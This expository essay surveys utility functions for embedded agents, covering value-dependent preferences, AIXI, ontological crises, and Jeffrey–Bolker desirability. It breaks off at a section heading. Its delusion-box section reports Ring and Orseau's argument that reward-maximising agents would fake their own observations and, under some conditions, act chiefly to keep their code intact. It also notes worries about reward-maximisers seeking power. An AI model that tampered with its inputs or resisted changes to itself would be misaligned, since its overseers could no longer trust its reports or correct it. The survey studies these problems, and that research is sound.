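# Utility functions for agents that are part of the world they evaluate

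## The standard model: an agent outside the world it evaluates

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to work out what makes a set of preferences consistent, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim for. In most of this work the agent stands outside the outcomes it ranks, but real agents are part of the world. A person's values are physically part of it too, as are the values of everyone she deals with, so she can have preferences about values as readily as about money or weather. For example, parents want their children to turn out honest, and donors give more gladly to people who share their commitments. Such preferences are studied in decision theory, the economics of altruism, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it takes for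 something to be an agent.

Ann might care how another person, Bo, fares only if Bo shares her values, and Bo's values may refer to hers in turn. Ann then has a value-dependent preference, which is a preference whose content depends on what another agent values. Most people probably have a few of these. The standard model of a rational agent has trouble accommodating them because of how theorists built it.

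### Lotteries and utilities

Suppose Ann ranks three holidays, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, but they don't show how much better one holiday is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the source of this example, explains how to measure this with a lottery. Ann compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a ticket that gives her Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The probability of Cardiff is then varied until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, which is also the ticket's expected utility (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

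This assumes that Ann judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the conditions under which she does. She must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes one lottery at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, she must like the first at least as well as the third (transitivity). If she ranks Bangkok between the other two holidays, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good to her as Bangkok (continuity). And if she likes one lottery at least as well as another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both must not change that (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that Ann's preferences over lotteries meet these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

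The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit, so 1, 4 and 5 represent preferences over the three holidays as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 do. The choice of scale doesn't matter for one person, but it matters when Ann adds Bo's utility to hers. Doubling all of Bo's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged but doubles his contribution to the sum. A regard weight, the number by which one agent multiplies another's payoff or utility when adding it to its own, therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen a scale for Bo. The theorem gives no basis for choosing that scale, even when two people rank every lottery the same way.

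### Savage's acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers the commoner case in which the agent has to supply her own. Savage separated states of the world, which the agent can't control and is unsure about, from consequences (most later writers say "outcomes"), which are what she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. A stroll without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a miserable wet walk to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. Savage proved that if Ann's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over states, and a utility function u over consequences, unique but for its zero and unit, such that she ranks each act f by

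$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i).$$

This model seems at first to have room for Ann's feelings about Bo. Savage's consequences have to include whatever matters to their evaluation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that is close to Ann's case, drinking lemonade with a friend who loves lemonade and drinking it with a friend who loves cocoa are different outcomes if the agent cares about the difference. Similarly, "Bo prospers and shares my values" can be one consequence and "Bo prospers and does not share them" another, and Ann can care only about the first.

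Decision theorists make the same move in response to a puzzle due to Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400, and this pair of preferences violates independence. One repair is to count getting nothing after passing up a certain $2,400 as a different and worse outcome than simply getting nothing, which removes the violation. Critics worry that enough redescription can make any behaviour count as rational. The worry has less force against Ann, since what Bo values is a fact about Bo that nobody invented to save the theory.

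Ann's trouble is that Savage's theorem applies only if she has preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to consequences. If the states specify what Bo values, one of these acts assigns the consequence "Bo prospers and shares my values" to a state where he doesn't share them. Nobody could perform that act, and it is hard to see what it would mean to prefer it. The more detailed the consequences are, the more of these impossible acts there are.

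Savage's counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, raises a further difficulty because it is plausible only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat the length of her life as a state, since smoking shortens it. She has to use something like her body's propensity to react to smoke instead. Similarly, if Ann's conduct can change what Bo values, or what she values herself, then those values can't be states. Perhaps the states can always be redescribed so that they are independent of her acts. But to find such a description, Ann must already know which facts depend on her acts, and Savage wanted to derive her beliefs from her preferences. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, avoids both difficulties, but in his theory preferences no longer determine a single set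 of beliefs.

### AIXI

Computer scientists separate the agent from the world more literally. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, modelled them as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write on tapes. One shared tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and another carries percepts back, each consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't read. The machines take turns, and the agent's utility is the sum of its future rewards. This is the plainest form of the Cartesian model, in which the agent is separate from its environment and only actions and percepts pass between them.

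AIXI is Hutter's account of what the best agent would do if it didn't know which environment it faced. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. q is a program for the environment, U is the universal computer that runs it (not a utility function), and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that would answer the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple environments count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating max and Σ express planning, in which the agent takes the best action at every step, averaging over what the environment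 may send back. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, but researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does so on the grounds that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior weights, though other agents may do better in some environments.

In the original version of AIXI, rewards come from outside the agent. Hutter designed it this way because people would be the environment the machine communicated with, and they would want to dictate what is good. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with any continuous utility function on histories, which are full records of actions and percepts, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. Wyeth and Hutter made the change partly because a reward-maximiser would arguably seek power whatever rewards its makers chose to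 give. With a utility function, a user can set the goal separately from the rest of the agent.

Even so, the agent is barely part of what it evaluates. Its death, for example, can appear only as a history that stops. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 and always playing safe is worth 1. The agent avoids death only because death ends its rewards.

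### Three assumptions

All these models have a fixed set of outcomes. The agent's values are a parameter of the problem and not part of any outcome. Other agents' values matter only through what those agents do.

Savage took his set of outcomes as given, and his theory doesn't determine whether the set contains every logically possible outcome, those the modeller recognises, or those the agent recognises. If the theory is to describe Ann's own reasoning, the set has to contain the outcomes Ann recognises, and she may have left some out. She may also have included outcomes involving things that don't exist. This can lead to an ontological crisis, in which an agent's improved world model (its description of what exists and how it changes) no longer contains the things its utility function refers to.

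The assumption about the agent's own values is harder to maintain when an agent cares about its inner states. *Values*, a short introductory page on agent foundations, gives the example of pain, which people have preferences about even though it is on the agent's side of the Cartesian boundary between agent and world. A further example is preferences about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen asked in the 1970s whether expected utility theory could accommodate them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes those investigations as preliminary.

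The models differ in how firmly they exclude other people's values. In Savage's framework the exclusion is mostly a habit, since a modeller can write a friend's tastes into the outcome and accept the drawbacks described above. In AIXI it follows from the set-up. Bo is part of the program q, and Ann can't read q's work tape. Whether Bo shares her values or only ever behaves as though he does, the history is the same, and so is the utility. If Ann were an AIXI agent, even of Wyeth and Hutter's more general kind, she could not prefer a Bo who shares her values to one who only acts that way.

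### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, illustrates the contrast between the two kinds of agent with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she acts on, reasons about and evaluates. She has no clearly separated inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world and can't store a detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

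AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. It considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct repair, which is to let the agent treat its own actions as more data for the same rules to explain. One obstacle is that AIXI's actions don't come from the distribution it believes in, so a process outside all its hypotheses generates its history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets a standard that a better theory would have to meet. The policies the agent considers must include its own, and the universes it considers must include every one that results from pairing one of those policies with one of the environments under consideration. Ann and Bo need at least that much, because if both were AIXI agents, neither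 would have a hypothesis that fitted the other. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) takes the opposite starting point, treating the environment as a computation that simulates the agent.

Being part of the world also makes choice itself hard to make sense of. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five, the probability of its taking the ten is zero, and the expected value of taking the ten, calculated by ordinary conditioning, is 0/0. A worse case is an agent that looks for proofs about what each action would yield and takes the five if it can prove that five pays more. Given enough time, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result about when a system can prove that its own proofs are sound.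 The agent makes the conclusion true by acting on it, because if it never takes the ten, anything follows from the supposition that it does.

Emmy's goals are as vulnerable as her choices because they are part of her and she can alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure of improving herself without undermining her original goals.

### Ann's preference and the idea of a fixed point

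Mutual dependence need not cause trouble. Suppose for a moment that Ann and Bo care about each other unconditionally. Some outcome is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Bo before either counts the other, and each adds half of the other's utility:

$$U_{Ann}=4+\tfrac12\,U_{Bo},\qquad U_{Bo}=1+\tfrac12\,U_{Ann}.$$

Although each value depends on the other, 6 for Ann and 4 for Bo satisfy both equations, since 4 + 2 = 6 and 1 + 3 = 4. This pair is a fixed point, an assignment of values that stays the same when each agent's value is recalculated from the others'. These equations have only one fixed point, and repeated recalculation approaches it even from a bad first guess. Starting with 4 for Ann and 1 for Bo gives 4.5 and 3, then 5.5 and 3.25, then 5.625 and 3.75.

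Ann's real preference is conditional, and it can be unstable in four ways. The simplest version shows the first two. Suppose the only value at issue is whether to care about the other person (what sharing values means in general is a harder question). Ann cares about Bo if and only if Bo cares about her.

1. **It may have no consistent value.** Let Bo be contrary, and care about Ann exactly if she doesn't care about him. If Ann cares, Bo doesn't, so Ann doesn't, so Bo does, so Ann does. Half-hearted care on both sides would be consistent, but Ann's rule as it stands has no halves.

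2. **It may have several.** Let Bo follow the same rule as Ann. Both may care, or neither, and each arrangement is a fixed point. With the numbers above, the same outcome is worth 6 to Ann if they care and 4 if they don't, and nothing in the two rules selects between them.

3. **It may change when her world model changes.** Ann knows Bo only by letter, and discovers that two people have been writing the letters in turn, one of whom shares her values. Her preference depended on what Bo values, and there is no longer a Bo to do the valuing.

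4. **It may change with her own choice.** Ann considers a job that would, she knows, bring her values round to Bo's. If she takes it, he shares her values and his welfare counts with her. If she declines, it counts for nothing. How good the job is depends partly on how much Bo's welfare counts, and that depends on whether she takes the job.

Homer's Ulysses is a stock case in decision theory. He foresaw that the sirens' song would change what he wanted, and he could order his crew to tie him to the mast. He could at least judge the whole voyage by the preferences he had before it. Ann can try to judge the job the same way, but her preference refers to "my values", and she has to decide whether that means the values she has now or the ones she will have after she starts work.

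## Utility functions when the model of the world changes

When Ann learns that two people have been writing Bo's letters, her model of the world improves, but her preference no longer refers to anything in it. She could have avoided this problem by caring only about her own observations, since the letters on her desk are the same however many people wrote them. As de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the set of possible percept sequences is one part of an agent's world model that doesn't change. AIXI in its original form maximizes only rewards that arrive as percepts, so it can't have an ontological crisis.

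But an Ann of this kind wouldn't care about Bo. She would care about letters, and she could write those herself.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI the means to do just that. They put a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box to run. The environment sends out an observation, written $o^e$, and what reaches the agent is

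$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring.

An agent that maximises reward will use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. Suppose it believes the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄, out of a maximum of 1, if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 gives an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if rewards are perfect in every environment without a box. So the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of P. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

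Replacing the agent's reward with a goal doesn't stop it from using the delusion box to fake its observations if the goal is still defined by what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step it has to wait. If it could reach the goal in three steps by faking observations or in ten steps without faking them, it will try the box as long as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly also uses the box, to give itself monotonous observations that are easy to predict.

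The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as it can about its environment. It learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep the box switched on. Ring and Orseau present all of these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and the last one is about an ideal version of the agent that already knows its environment. This kind of agent is also little use to Ann, because it values knowledge for its own sake and is interested in Bo only as long as he surprises it.

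Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because only a change to its code can interrupt its perfect rewards.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard based the remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) on his own experience. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and quiet, and he supposed they were resting in the kitchen. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he had to judge it from his mental model of the house. A device that played him contented dog noises would have made that model less accurate without making the dogs any happier.

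Hibbard's agents work out utility in two steps. They start by finding the program q that best explains their history h of actions and observations, balancing how well q predicts the history against how simple q is:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs, as AIXI's does. They then compute utility from the states that the chosen model attributes to the world. The history usually leaves open several sequences z of hidden states, so the agent averages over them:

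$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent guesses the next position of a hidden switch that resets at random every fourth step and otherwise stays put. The agent gets 1 for each correct guess, and it can either watch the switch or overwrite what it sees. If it watches, it is certain of three positions in four and has an even chance of guessing the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly and must infer from two that it does. Again it doesn't tamper with its observations, because faking them would make its estimates less accurate.

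Hibbard acknowledges that these are two examples and not a theorem about a class of agents. They also make the method look slightly better than it is, because in both games the agent gets utility by guessing right, so it benefits directly from looking. An agent that cared about John Smith's health would gain nothing by faking a healthy John Smith, because its own actions are part of the history and its model would take the faking into account. But unlike the agents in the games, it would have reason to look only when looking might help it do something for him. Similarly, Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model doesn't need further observations to predict what comes next, and its utility function gives them no extra value.

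The greater difficulty is that a designer has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned a model of the world. This is easy in chess, where the designer can supply the whole model, and impossible if nothing is known about the environment. The physical world is an intermediate case. If the agent should care about a particular person, John Smith, the designer might provide his name, address, description and photographs, and leave the agent to find something in its learned model that fits.

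Nothing in the agent's model may fit the specification, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Several things may fit, and Hibbard's method provides no way to choose between them. The match can also change as the agent learns more. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match the intended objects, which is reasonable for people and buildings. The method also depends on the model being right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

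Ann's specification was "the person who writes me these letters", and it fitted one person until she learned more. Now it fits two.

### Carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one

De Blanc illustrates an ontological crisis with an agent trained on classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It now has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

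De Blanc proposed a procedure for finite-state models, a simple class in which the world has a finite number of hidden states. Each action x moves the world from one state to another with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$, and each state produces observations with probabilities given by a matrix A. The old and new models have the same possible actions and observations and differ only in their hidden states.

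The procedure looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The agent can then give each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. If φ assigns a new state probabilities over several old states, the new state gets the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, the procedure pairs it with a second map ψ in the other direction and asks how well each model could stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of an action in the new model. It could translate the present state into the old model with φ, let the action take effect there, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc's procedure therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

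$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. (The formula as printed has an extra factor in each of the two observation terms, which gives matrices of the wrong shape. The version here follows the description in the text.)

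De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places in a row, then discovers it has five. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. A hill-climbing search, which starts at random and makes small improvements until none is left, found several solutions. The table shows the best of ten runs. Its last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

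| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the answer is to stand at the new right end, as most people would say. The other goal shows how much this intuitive result depends on the choice of example. The agent can see the right end, so its observations identify that place in both models. It can't tell the middle places apart by sight, so the map averages between them. This makes standing in the exact middle half as good as standing in the second place, which may be right but isn't obviously so.

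The old and new models match less closely than one would expect from the utilities. If the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor, it reaches place 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and place 5 about 0.50. Translating the middle place into the old model and back recovers it with probability 0.276, although de Blanc reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it.

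De Blanc called the method ad hoc and listed many limitations. It is too slow for large models. It doesn't handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or limbs change. It also treats uncertainty about which model is right as different in kind from uncertainty about which state the world is in. An agent might instead do better with a single model, extending its utilities from some of the states to the rest.

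A more basic limit for Ann is that the procedure uses only the structure of the two models and not the names of the states, as de Blanc intended. Suppose both of her models contain a Bo who shares her values and a Bo who only acts as though he does, and the two behave alike in every circumstance. Swapping them makes no difference to the formula, so the procedure could as easily match the sincere Bo to the impostor as to himself. The two letter-writers would cause a different problem. The map would probably spread them over the states of the old Bo according to what they write, which would give Ann a utility for every new state. But those utilities would depend on how well each writer's conduct fits what she had expected of Bo, and she may want to know which of them, if either, was the friend she cared about.

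### Demski's case against utility on complete worlds

Hibbard and de Blanc both attach utility to the states of a model. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argued that a rational agent needn't have a utility function on complete states of any kind. He was arguing against a view he called reductive utility, which holds that a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and that utility is a computable function from worlds to numbers. Demski admitted that he might be attacking a straw man, since he had never seen the view written down and defended. He later added that he had made it more extreme than necessary to argue for several points at once.

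If worlds are arrangements of quarks and an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to identify these things from the quarks. Ann's would have to contain a detector for people and another for their values. These detectors would be hard to build, and she would have to rebuild them when her theory of physics improved.

A defender of utility functions can define them over everyday things instead of physical states. Ann's utility could depend on people and letters, with physics only describing in more detail how people and letters behave. Most people seem to manage in roughly this way. It works less well for values that don't clearly fit the everyday view of the world, such as the thought that a beautiful thing is worth having in the universe even if nobody ever sees it.

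In Demski's argument about computability, a utility function is computable if some program can read a complete description of a world, as an endless string of bits, and output that world's utility to any required accuracy. The program has to stop, so it can read only finitely many bits. Suppose an agent has a button that it may press on any day. The outcome is worth 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day never lowers the utility, provided the agent eventually presses the button.

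No program can compute this utility function. A world can be written as a string with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. If the string is all zeros, a correct program must print a number near −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand. If the string is a thousand zeros and then a 1, the program reads the same thousand digits and prints the same number, although the right answer is 10.

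One response is that the agent shouldn't have such a preference. A critical reviewer of Demski's essay asks whether anybody needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather see theorists understand the computable ones first. Another reason to be wary of them is that they may have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that one exists when the utility function is continuous, but this one isn't, since worlds that agree for arbitrarily long can still differ in utility by 20. If the function also slightly rewards patience, so that pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, there is no best day to press, because the next day is always better.

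On the other hand, wanting something to happen eventually is ordinary. Someone can want a lost script to be read again one day without setting a deadline. Demski thinks that if such preferences are legitimate, reductive utility must be abandoned.

### Desirability without worlds

Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the main theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, beliefs and desires have the same objects, which are propositions. Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, the value the agent gives to its being true. Desirabilities have to average correctly. For two incompatible propositions A and B,

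$$Des(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,Des(A)+P(B)\,Des(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Suppose Ann gives "Bo shares my values" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10, and its negation a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of 2. One or the other must be true, so the desirability of things as they stand is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Learning that Bo shares her values would be good news, because 10 is more than 4.4.

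Ann may then notice that Bo could share her values in two ways. Perhaps he would still hold them if they cost him something, or perhaps he would drop them. She gives the first possibility a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 16, and the second a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 7. The desirability of "Bo shares my values" is now

$$\frac{0.1\times16+0.2\times7}{0.1+0.2}=\frac{3}{0.3}=10,$$

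as it was before. She can divide either part again in the same way. At no stage does she need a finest description of the world from which all the other values follow. In the usual theory an agent has utilities for complete worlds and derives the value of everything else from them. Here Ann starts with values for the propositions she can think about, and the formula only requires them to fit together. A complete world, if there is one, is just a proposition that settles everything. Bolker's axioms in fact assume that every proposition can be divided further, although Demski doubts that Jeffrey was committed to this as philosophy.

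This makes an ontological crisis somewhat less serious. Tables and quarks have the same standing, since an agent infers both from its experience. De Blanc's thermostat could keep valuing "the room is at 20 degrees" after it adopts a quantum model of the world, and add propositions about quantum fields alongside it.

Jeffrey's theory also suits agents that are part of the world. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sets two requirements for a theory of such an agent. It should include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself, and it should never require her to rank something she considers impossible. Savage's theory violates the second requirement because it has her rank impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory satisfies both, so Ann can assign a probability to "Bo shares my values" while also wanting it to be true and being able to affect whether it is.

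The button looks more manageable too. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its prospects are then worth 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever presses falls to 1/3 and the desirability to about −3.3. After two days these are 1/5 and −6, and after three 1/9 and about −7.8. The agent never needs to examine an infinite string, because it only revises a number each morning. (As Demski says, an agent with these beliefs would simply press the button at once.)

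His reviewer replied that the probabilities had been chosen to make the sum easy. Suppose instead that a series of coin tosses picks a computer program at random, and that the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Running programs for n steps is enough to work out the probability of a press on day n. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program ever halts, which no program can compute. So moving from worlds to propositions makes some uncomputable preferences usable, but not others. No one knows how often the usable kind occurs in practice.

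### Where the propositions come from

The same reviewer objects, more damagingly, that Jeffrey and Bolker start with the propositions already in place. A full answer to the problem of changing models would need a language in which the agent forms its propositions, a rule for revising their desirabilities as observations come in, and a proof that agents who follow the rule do well. The reviewer also argues that utility functions don't need replacing, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and handles changes of ontology.

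I think the first part of this has to be right, or at least Ann's case suggests so.

Dividing a proposition works when she discovers a distinction within it, such as between a Bo who would give something up for his values and a Bo who wouldn't. But if she discovers that Bo is two people, there is no Bo, so "Bo shares my values" doesn't divide into parts, and the averaging formula doesn't determine which of her new propositions should get the 10. Similarly, the thermostat can keep valuing a room at 20 degrees, but to act on that value it needs a way to identify which arrangements of quantum fields make the room 20 degrees. De Blanc was trying to automate this translation.

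Demski hopes to fill the gap with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted. The reasoner can revise its expectations however it likes, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Applied to preferences, this approach replaces the utility function with an uncertain quantity, "how good things are", which the agent keeps re-estimating. The estimate never has to become a function of any particular list of objects, which is attractive for an agent whose list keeps changing.

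In the simple button problem, such an agent presses if it has any doubt that it will press later. But when waiting brings some benefit, it may wait forever. Each day it expects to press eventually, and it may never learn otherwise, because logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about questions such as whether a program ever halts. Demski compares this belief to the nonstandard numbers of mathematical logic, which are larger than every ordinary number (1, 2, 3 and so on) yet involve no contradiction. In effect, the agent expects to press the button on a day with such a number. Demski accepts that people who had built such a system might object strongly, and he considers how to correct it an open problem. The reviewer concluded that logical induction might do what Demski wants, but that he hadn't yet shown it.

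### Probabilities for one's own acts

Because acts are propositions in Jeffrey's theory, Ann has a probability for "I will take the job" just as she has one for rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think she can't assess them this way while she is still deciding. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi concludes that a decision theory should not allow probabilities for the options under consideration.

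One of their arguments is about betting. Suppose somebody offers Ann a bet that costs £60 and pays £100 if she takes the job. If her probability of taking the job were 0.5, she ought to refuse the bet. But she can buy the bet, take the job and make £40. Whether she does so depends on the £40 and on how much she wants the job, not on how likely she is to take it. So if a probability is a willingness to bet at certain odds, she has no probability of taking the job. Their other argument is that such a probability would be useless, since Ann chooses by comparing the two options, not by asking which she is more likely to choose.

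*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) critically examines both arguments. The betting argument depends on a conceptual link between probabilities and betting rates, which someone who takes a probability to be simply a degree of belief can reject. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek asks why a person who has a probability this morning for drinking red wine tonight should have to lose it on starting to think about the choice, and he suggests several uses for such probabilities. Liu and Price defend Spohn and Levi on other grounds, which concern how people know their own present states of mind. Roughly, Ann can't find out what she is going to do as if it were a fact about someone else, because she answers the question by deciding.

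The argument from uselessness is correct about the choice itself. Ann compares the desirability of taking the job with that of declining it, and she can calculate both from conditional probabilities, without knowing how likely she is to take it. But some of her other probabilities do depend on how likely she is to take it. Suppose Bo is certain to share her values if she takes the job, and has a probability of 0.125 of sharing them if she declines. Her 0.3 for "Bo shares my values" then requires a probability of 0.2 that she takes the job, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If she is not allowed to assign the 0.2, she is not allowed the 0.3 either, or the 4.4 that she calculated from it. An agent who is part of the world affects a great deal of it, so a ban on predicting her own acts also rules out probabilities for everything that depends on them.

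Allowing such probabilities has its own drawbacks. If Ann becomes certain that she will decline, the desirability of taking the job is 0/0, as it was for the agent with the five and the ten. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* accepts that the theory can't evaluate an option the agent is certain to reject, and reinterprets many claims about what one should have done. Suppose somebody walks into one of two rooms, finds nothing, and learns that there was $100 in the other. On this account, the useful part of "I should have gone into the other room" is a lesson about which room to enter next time.

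An agent's beliefs about her own situation sometimes have no stable value. A reader of the same essay describes a game that lasts seven days. Each day the player chooses one of two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets her choice. The money is placed at random on the first day, and afterwards it is always in the envelope she didn't choose the day before. She can't randomise, so she presumably makes the same choice every day. If she thinks the left envelope is likelier to hold the money, she takes it every day, and the money is in the right envelope on six days out of seven. If she favours the right envelope, the reverse happens. Assigning even odds is no better, because whichever envelope she settles on will be empty on those six days. One author replied that "today" needs a precise meaning before anyone can assign probabilities here, and conceded that some such beliefs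 may have no fixed point.

### Preferences that fit two sets of beliefs

Savage could recover a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. Bolker's theorem, in general, can't, and Ann's numbers show why. Move the zero of her scale to her present position, so that 4.4 becomes 0. "Bo shares my values" then has a desirability of 5.6, and its negation has −2.4. Now take each proposition, multiply its probability by 1 + Des/8, and divide its desirability by the same factor:

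| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo shares my values | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.51 | 3.29 |
| He doesn't | 0.7 | −2.4 | 0.49 | −3.43 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the new desirabilities still average to 0. The same holds for any finer propositions Ann considers, and her ranking of them stays the same, as long as none has a desirability of −8 or lower. So the two sets of numbers represent the same preferences. In the first, Ann thinks that Bo probably doesn't share her values, and the difference between his sharing them and not is worth 8 to her. In the second, she thinks that he probably does, and the difference is worth about 6.7.

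One way to restore a single answer is to assume that there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be. Every factor of this kind then eventually produces a negative probability, so only the original numbers remain possible. Another way is to take Ann's judgements about which of two things is more likely as given, alongside her preferences. Without some such addition, an observer who knew all of Ann's preferences still couldn't tell whether she thought Bo more likely than not to share her values.

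## Identifying what another agent values

Ann has been assigning a probability to "Bo shares my values" without saying how she would check it. Bo is made of cells and chemicals, and none of these contains a list of outcomes with a number beside each one. To evaluate him by his own values, she needs a rule that takes a physical system and returns a utility function.

### Oesterheld's posterior over utility functions

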